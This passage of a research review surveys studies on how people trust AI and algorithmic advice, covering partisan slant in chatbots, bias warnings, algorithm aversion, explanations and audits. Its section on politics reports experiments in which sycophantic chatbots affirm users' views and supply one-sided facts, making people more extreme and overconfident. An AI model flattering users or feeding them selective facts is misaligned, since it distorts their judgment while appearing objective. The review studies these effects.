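In the second experiment, the researchers also tested the effect of the label by telling some participants that a person had written a reply and others that an AI had written the same reply. The human label raised trust in the adviser's ability by 0.56 points and moral trust by 1.09. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people had a general faith in machines. However, moral trust covers whether the adviser is considerate and shows goodwill, and people may think a machine lacks these qualities even if they consider it impartial.

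The label did not detectably change how much the advice influenced people. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gallegos and colleagues that also found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Telling users that advice comes from an AI may therefore make them more sceptical of the adviser without reducing the advice's influence on them.

People can also trust a chatbot more than a person when each writes its own advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a charitable donation with an AI chatbot, discuss it with another person, or receive no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also as more sycophantic. The AI advisers shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, so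 the ratings may reflect better arguments rather than a belief about machines. Neither kind of adviser had a detectable effect on donations.

Telling people that a chat partner is an AI may change what they ask it for. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants discussed an upcoming personal decision with a chat partner described as either AI or human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI were more likely to treat it as an oracle on a subjective question. Someone who does this may give the chatbot more influence over the decision, even if they trust it no more than they would trust a friend.

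### Agreement and disagreement on politics

Political conversations show a clearer link between agreement and perceived bias. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the first in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In it, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm one group's views on gun control and question another's. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a fourth talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

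Participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. They had some reason to suspect the disagreeing chatbots, which were following instructions to challenge them, but the agreeing chatbots had equally one-sided instructions.

In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts and others only expressed agreement or disagreement. It was the one-sided facts that made people's views more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A developer could therefore remove a chatbot's compliments and still leave most of its effect on opinions. The chatbot might even look more objective, because one-sided facts contain no obvious flattery.

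### Perceived political slant

A chatbot can also lean in one direction for every user. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger.

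OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Models from Elon Musk's xAI came second, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. In a later round, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, people judged xAI's Grok the most left-leaning of all, and Google's Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable slant.

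Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) also reports that instructing models to be neutral significantly reduced their perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. People trusted the neutral answers more and rated them as better. One neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that there was no consensus. Neutral answers used words like "complex" and "balance" more often, so the improvement could come partly from sounding even-handed.

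Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 divisive issues. Each participant stated a position on an issue and then rated one answer without knowing which model had produced it. These are average approval scores, from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
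| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, no special instructions | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, no special instructions | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, no special instructions | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Stray and colleagues use these scores to define neutrality. They first rule out any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores. On average, Grok's gap is as small as the balanced answer's, but the first step rules Grok out because both sides liked the balanced answer more. When the researchers applied the definition to each issue separately, the balanced answer was the neutral choice on 60% of them.

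Approval was less than 10% lower when people heard both sides than when they heard only what they already believed. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including one participant who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

On average, people rated a one-sided answer in their favour as at least as fair as a balanced one, with a difference of no more than 2%. Their ratings of approval, bias and fairness also rose and fell together. People who call an answer unbiased may mostly mean that they approve of it.

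Perceived slant can also differ from the slant that researchers find in the text. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in a 2026 Washington Post audit, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning answers in 80% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. But a replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, found that Claude's figure depended heavily on the set-up. It was 38% under the Post's conditions, 17% without the word limit, 9% without any of the Post's general instructions, and zero when questions about fringe views were also left out. Someone who asks for a two-sentence answer may therefore see more partisan answers than someone who sets no limit.

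### Warnings about bias

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether a chatbot persuades people less when it seems biased. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change each person's mind over three rounds. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's views. Others read this and also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

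| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.20 |
| Biased against the participant's party | 0.93 |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Because DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warnings at random, this is better evidence that perceived bias matters than the correlation Cheng and colleagues found. The warned participants kept listening to the chatbot, and those who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more. They were also less likely to abandon a mistaken belief altogether (22% did, compared with 34% of those without a warning), so suspicion of bias made them more resistant to accurate information.

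A fourth group read that AI systems may be biased, but not in which direction. This had almost no effect. Apparently, bias in a chatbot bothered people only when they were told it was against them. But the general warning was mild, and participants also read that designers try to produce balanced answers.

Among people who received no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Most did not have strong opinions about its politics during the study in December 2025 and January 2026. That could change as politicians argue about "woke AI".

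### Faith in machines or approval of agreement?

People may bring to chatbots an older belief that machines are neutral, known as the machine heuristic. The experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* supports this, since only the label differed. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) also reports a 2025 finding that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and therefore resist opposing views less when a chatbot presents them. But a strong belief in neutral machines is hard to reconcile with people's lower trust in advice labelled as AI, or with Americans of both parties seeing a slant in most major models.

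Alternatively, people may call any adviser objective if it agrees with them. This would explain why participants saw bias only in the chatbots that disagreed with them, why they thought one-sided answers in their favour were fair, and why a warning worked only when it named an opponent. But Democrats were willing to call left-leaning answers slanted, which fits less well with this explanation. Hall also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers that people had judged unslanted higher in quality than answers that favoured their own party.

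On politics, there is stronger evidence that people approve of chatbots that agree with them, but people can still recognise a slant in their favour. They may find this harder in a personal quarrel. Most Americans have heard the case against their own view of gun control, but someone who describes a fight with a sister gives the chatbot only one side and may not know what the reply leaves out.

The second experiment by Cheng and colleagues can compare the two explanations because it varied both the label and whether the adviser agreed, and measured perceived objectivity. If people believe machines are neutral, the AI label should raise objectivity ratings even when the reply criticises them. If they approve of agreement, a supportive reply should raise the ratings equally whether they think a person or an AI wrote it.

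## What makes people trust algorithms more, and does it help them decide better?

A chatbot that flatters people can win their trust without giving them better advice. Attempts to overcome algorithm aversion can also increase trust without improving decisions, because it is easier to count how many people use an algorithm than to find out whether it helps them decide better. Most of these attempts let people adjust the algorithm's answers, explain how it works, or give other information about it, such as its past accuracy.

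### Letting people adjust the answers

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people abandoned a model after seeing it err, and then looked for a remedy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they asked 288 people to predict how high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Everyone read that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who could only use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

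People were almost as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts only slightly. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model if they couldn't change its forecasts, 71% whether they could move them by 10 percentiles or 5, and 68% if they could move them by only 2. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles hardly helps when the model is off by 17.5 percentiles, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to correct it.

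In both experiments, people who could adjust the model also made smaller errors and earned more money. This was mainly because more of them used the model; their adjustments contributed little. A third experiment let people choose a method after a practice round. The average error was 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model's forecasts unaltered, 17.9 for those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 20.3 for those who adjusted them as much as they liked, and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts.

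Two later experiments tested the same remedy:

| Experiment | Chose the algorithm, fixed answers | Chose the algorithm, adjustable answers | Effect of adjustment on errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first | 32% | 76% | Smaller |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second | 47% | 70% | Smaller |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% | Smaller (from 128 to 110 bikes) |
| Sele and Chugunova | 66% | 73% | Larger (from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles) |

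In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bikes on average. Most participants did worse, but 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had been able to see its predictions. Some people can evidently improve on a forecast when they can see it.

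Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same maths test and model but changed the alternative. Their 292 participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, which were equally accurate and differed from the model's by at most 2 percentiles. Participants chose the algorithm two-thirds of the time even when they couldn't adjust its forecasts. Letting them make adjustments raised this share by 7 percentage points and made the final forecasts slightly worse.

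Letting people adjust a model's estimates can reduce error in one experiment and increase it in another. Suppose people miss by 25 percentiles on their own, the model misses by 18, and people's adjustments raise that to 19. If the option to adjust increases the share who use the model from 32% to 76%, the average error falls from about 22.8 to 20.4. If everyone would have used the model anyway, the average error rises from 18 to 19. Control is therefore worth offering to people who would otherwise ignore a good algorithm, but it may make estimates less accurate among people who would have used it anyway.

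Sele and Chugunova's participants adjusted 60% of the forecasts that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust a forecast, they also changed the worse ones by less. This casts doubt on the hope behind laws that require human oversight, which is that a person will catch the algorithm's worst mistakes.

Participants had little chance of doing better than the model, because they saw only the facts it had already used. If a student looked average on all nine facts but came near the top, participants could not have predicted this from the profile, though a teacher who knew the student might have. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were still more confident in them than those who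 could not (48 out of 100, against 41).

People may also want control over forecasts that come from another person. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people an earlier participant's forecasts instead of the model's. When people could adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles, the share who accepted them rose from 21% to 41% for the earlier participant's and from 46% to 69% for the model's. People seem reluctant to commit to any adviser they know to be imperfect.

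The effect is also somewhat less dependable than it appears in the table. A 2024 paper also titled *Overcoming algorithm aversion* compared different kinds of control and only partly confirmed that letting people adjust the output helps. Letting people choose which algorithm to train reduced aversion, but letting them change the inputs did not. Combining control over the process with control over the output was no better than either alone.

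### Explaining how it works

Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes how Cadario and colleagues showed that people overestimate how well they understand a doctor's decisions. Participants rated how well they understood the way a dermatologist, or an algorithm, examines skin scans for cancer. They then had to write down how it is done and rate their understanding again. Their ratings fell significantly for the dermatologist but not for the algorithm, because they had already known that they didn't understand the algorithm.

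*The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* suggests one reason for this illusion is that people project their own thinking onto others, especially others who seem similar to them. A patient can imagine comparing two moles herself and assume the dermatologist does the same, but she has no such picture of how the algorithm works.

Cadario and colleagues then showed some participants a diagram of how moles are judged by their asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. The diagram made people feel they understood the algorithm better, and they became more willing to use it without becoming less willing to see a doctor. A brief explanation also worked in Google advertisements for a skin cancer app. Cadario told Science|Business that explanations are good for developers as well as patients "because it will drive adoption".

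If the app is good, wider adoption helps patients. But the same diagram could describe a bad app, since a program can examine the border and colour of a mole and still misjudge it. These experiments measured how well people felt they understood the algorithm and whether they would use it, so they can't show whether anyone became better at recognising a wrong diagnosis.

Bohlen and colleagues showed half of their participants charts of how the model's forecast changed with temperature, time of day and the other inputs. Among the people who had to decide whether to use the model, 64% of those with charts chose it, compared with 60% of those without. The average error was 109 bikes with charts and 116 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect on accuracy this small.

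*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people spot bad advice. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right about exactly 75% of them, which ensured that some of its advice was bad. Half the participants read a short explanation with the advice. Half also saw two further verdicts from the AI, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications.

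| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points, which Mishra and colleagues count as support for using explanations. The gain came from people agreeing with the AI more often when it was right, with no sign that they caught more of its mistakes. The separate verdicts had a similar effect when the AI was right, but made people significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice. Even participants who had both explanations and separate verdicts were right only 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have achieved if they had ignored the photographs and always followed the AI.

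The separate verdicts swayed people when the verdicts agreed, even though the researchers had arranged the listings so that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. This reaction is understandable, because agreement between two methods is often informative outside the laboratory. But people also ignored disagreement between the verdicts, which might have prompted them to look more closely at the car.

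The kind of explanation may affect whether people accept wrong advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, tested explanations that picked out passages from the evidence and described how each contributed to the AI's verdict. It reports that people did not accept more wrong advice with these explanations than with none. Earlier studies had found that smooth general summaries could persuade people of the wrong conclusion. A reader who can see the evidence may notice that a quoted passage doesn't support the claim, but she would be less likely to notice what the AI had left out. The paper warns that a selective choice of evidence could be very persuasive.

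*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers similar evidence, though it is only correlational. Participants who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. Reading the evidence may have made people more careful, or people who already had doubts may have chosen to read it. Some participants said they treated logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the verdict was unreliable.

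### Accuracy records, familiarity and names

Telling people how often an algorithm is right has mixed effects on their trust in it. *Decoding algorithm appreciation* (Mahmud, Islam and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which people rejected algorithms they knew to be better, and several in which the same knowledge persuaded people to accept them. In the paper's own experiment with 327 people, those who were more familiar with algorithms in general trusted them more, and this relationship was stronger when people had information about the algorithm's performance. Familiarity with the task made no significant difference.

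The researchers didn't assign familiarity at random, so people may have become familiar with algorithms because they already trusted them. The performance information was also always favourable, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a poor record would lower trust, as it should.

*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) describes a small study in which 32 physicians learned whether a model's estimates for a comparable group of patients had matched the result of a randomised trial. In all three scenarios that included this check, they thought the model more reliable when it passed and less reliable when it failed, although the changes were statistically significant in only one scenario. Useful information should be able to raise or lower trust in this way. However, 20 of the 32 could not correctly say what the check involved, so many of them were probably reacting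 to the word "successful" or "failed".

Other ways of raising trust don't depend on performance. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments with 1,167 people in which algorithms labeled "learning" were more popular than the same kind of algorithm without the label. The label is helpful if the algorithm does improve over time, but a seller could also attach it to one that stopped improving years ago, and customers would have no way of telling.

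Even the name used for a system can affect what people think of it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 people, in which only the name varied. The first compared ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "artificial intelligence" and "robot". The second used six of them in two of Min Kyung Lee's stories about decisions at work. The term changed how complex the system seemed and how people evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

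Researchers choose these names rather casually, which makes their experiments harder to compare. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants about "a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts", while Lee wrote only of an algorithm. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from such wording. Langer and colleagues point out that marketing departments can also take advantage of the choice of name. A company may gain some trust by renaming its software, even though the software will still make the same mistakes.

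### Publishing bias audits

A bias audit tests whether an algorithm treats groups differently, for instance by comparing how many qualified men and women it rejects. There is little direct evidence on how people react when a company publishes one. The closest evidence comes from Lima and colleagues, whose participants changed their ratings of an algorithm's objectivity after reading how it treated different groups. But those participants had no reason to doubt the researchers, while job applicants do have reason to doubt an employer. In the British hiring experiment, a company's statement that it had chosen its evaluator to prevent prejudice made no difference.

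*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) came closer to a real audit by showing some participants error rates that differed between groups, taken from tests of an actual computer vision system. An experiment on disclosure could show people similar tables of error rates and vary whether the employer or an independent auditor had produced them.

A good audit should make people more confident that an algorithm is impartial, but only in the respect that the auditor tested. For example, 300 qualified men and 300 qualified women, including 100 mothers, might apply for jobs. An algorithm that rejected 30 of the men, 30 of the mothers and none of the other women would pass an audit that compares men with women, because it rejected 10% of each sex, even though it rejected 30% of the mothers. Such an audit also can't show that the decisions were logical, since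 a firm that chose the applicants whose application numbers had the highest last digits would probably pass.

How much an audit should count also depends on whether the company would have published a bad result. Suppose half of all hiring algorithms are even-handed, and an audit passes 90% of those and 30% of the biased ones. After one pass, the chance that an algorithm is even-handed rises from 50% to 75%. If the company instead commissions up to three independent audits and publishes only the first pass, nearly every even-handed algorithm will get one, but so will about 66% of the biased ones. The published pass then raises the chance only to about 60%, so applicants who give it little weight may be judging it well.

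### The average effect of the remedies

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effects from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23.

The researchers sorted the remedies by whether they concerned the person, the algorithm or the context in which people use it. Changes to the context worked best, with a medium effect of 0.55. According to Capogrosso and colleagues, the most promising approaches include telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task more objectively.

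Both methods could raise trust in a poor algorithm just as well. Many people may find something useful even if it's inaccurate, such as a horoscope, and describing a task differently doesn't change how well an algorithm performs it. The meta-analysis measured aversion to algorithms, so its averages show how much that aversion fell, but not whether people made better decisions. Trusting an algorithm more does improve decisions in an experiment where the algorithm is clearly more accurate and people must choose between it and another forecaster. A manager who uses either method with a new, untested system can't assume that more trust will lead to better decisions.

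### Persuasion or better judgment?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A remedy that raises trust in good and bad systems alike doesn't help people tell them apart, so whether they benefit depends on which system they are using.

The invented figures below illustrate this for yes-or-no decisions like the ones about used cars. One remedy makes people follow all advice more often, while the other makes them follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often.

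| | Follow correct advice | Follow wrong advice | Right decisions if the AI is 75% accurate | Right decisions if the AI is 40% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 70% | 60% | 62.5% | 52% |
| Persuasion | 80% | 70% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Better judgment | 80% | 50% | 72.5% | 62% |

Both remedies seem to work with the 75% accurate AI, but persuasion makes decisions worse when the AI is only 40% accurate. A researcher who tested only the more accurate system could easily recommend the wrong remedy.

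A proper test would therefore need at least two algorithms, one clearly better than the other. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of the algorithms, with or without the remedy, and record each person's answer before and after the advice. They would check whether the remedy increased reliance on the better algorithm more than on the worse one, and whether people within each group became more likely to reject wrong advice. Adding a group that receives the same advice from a person would show whether the remedy's effect is specific to algorithms.

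The same design would work for perceived objectivity. The two algorithms would be equally accurate overall, but one would make errors evenly across men and women, while the other would make most of its errors about women. An audit report or an explanation is useful if it makes people rate the first algorithm as more objective and the second as less so. The experiment would have to be large, because Mishra and colleagues, with 240 people, could reliably detect a difference of about 3.7 percentage points in correct decisions between two halves of their sample, and it takes many more people to show that a remedy works better for one algorithm than for another.
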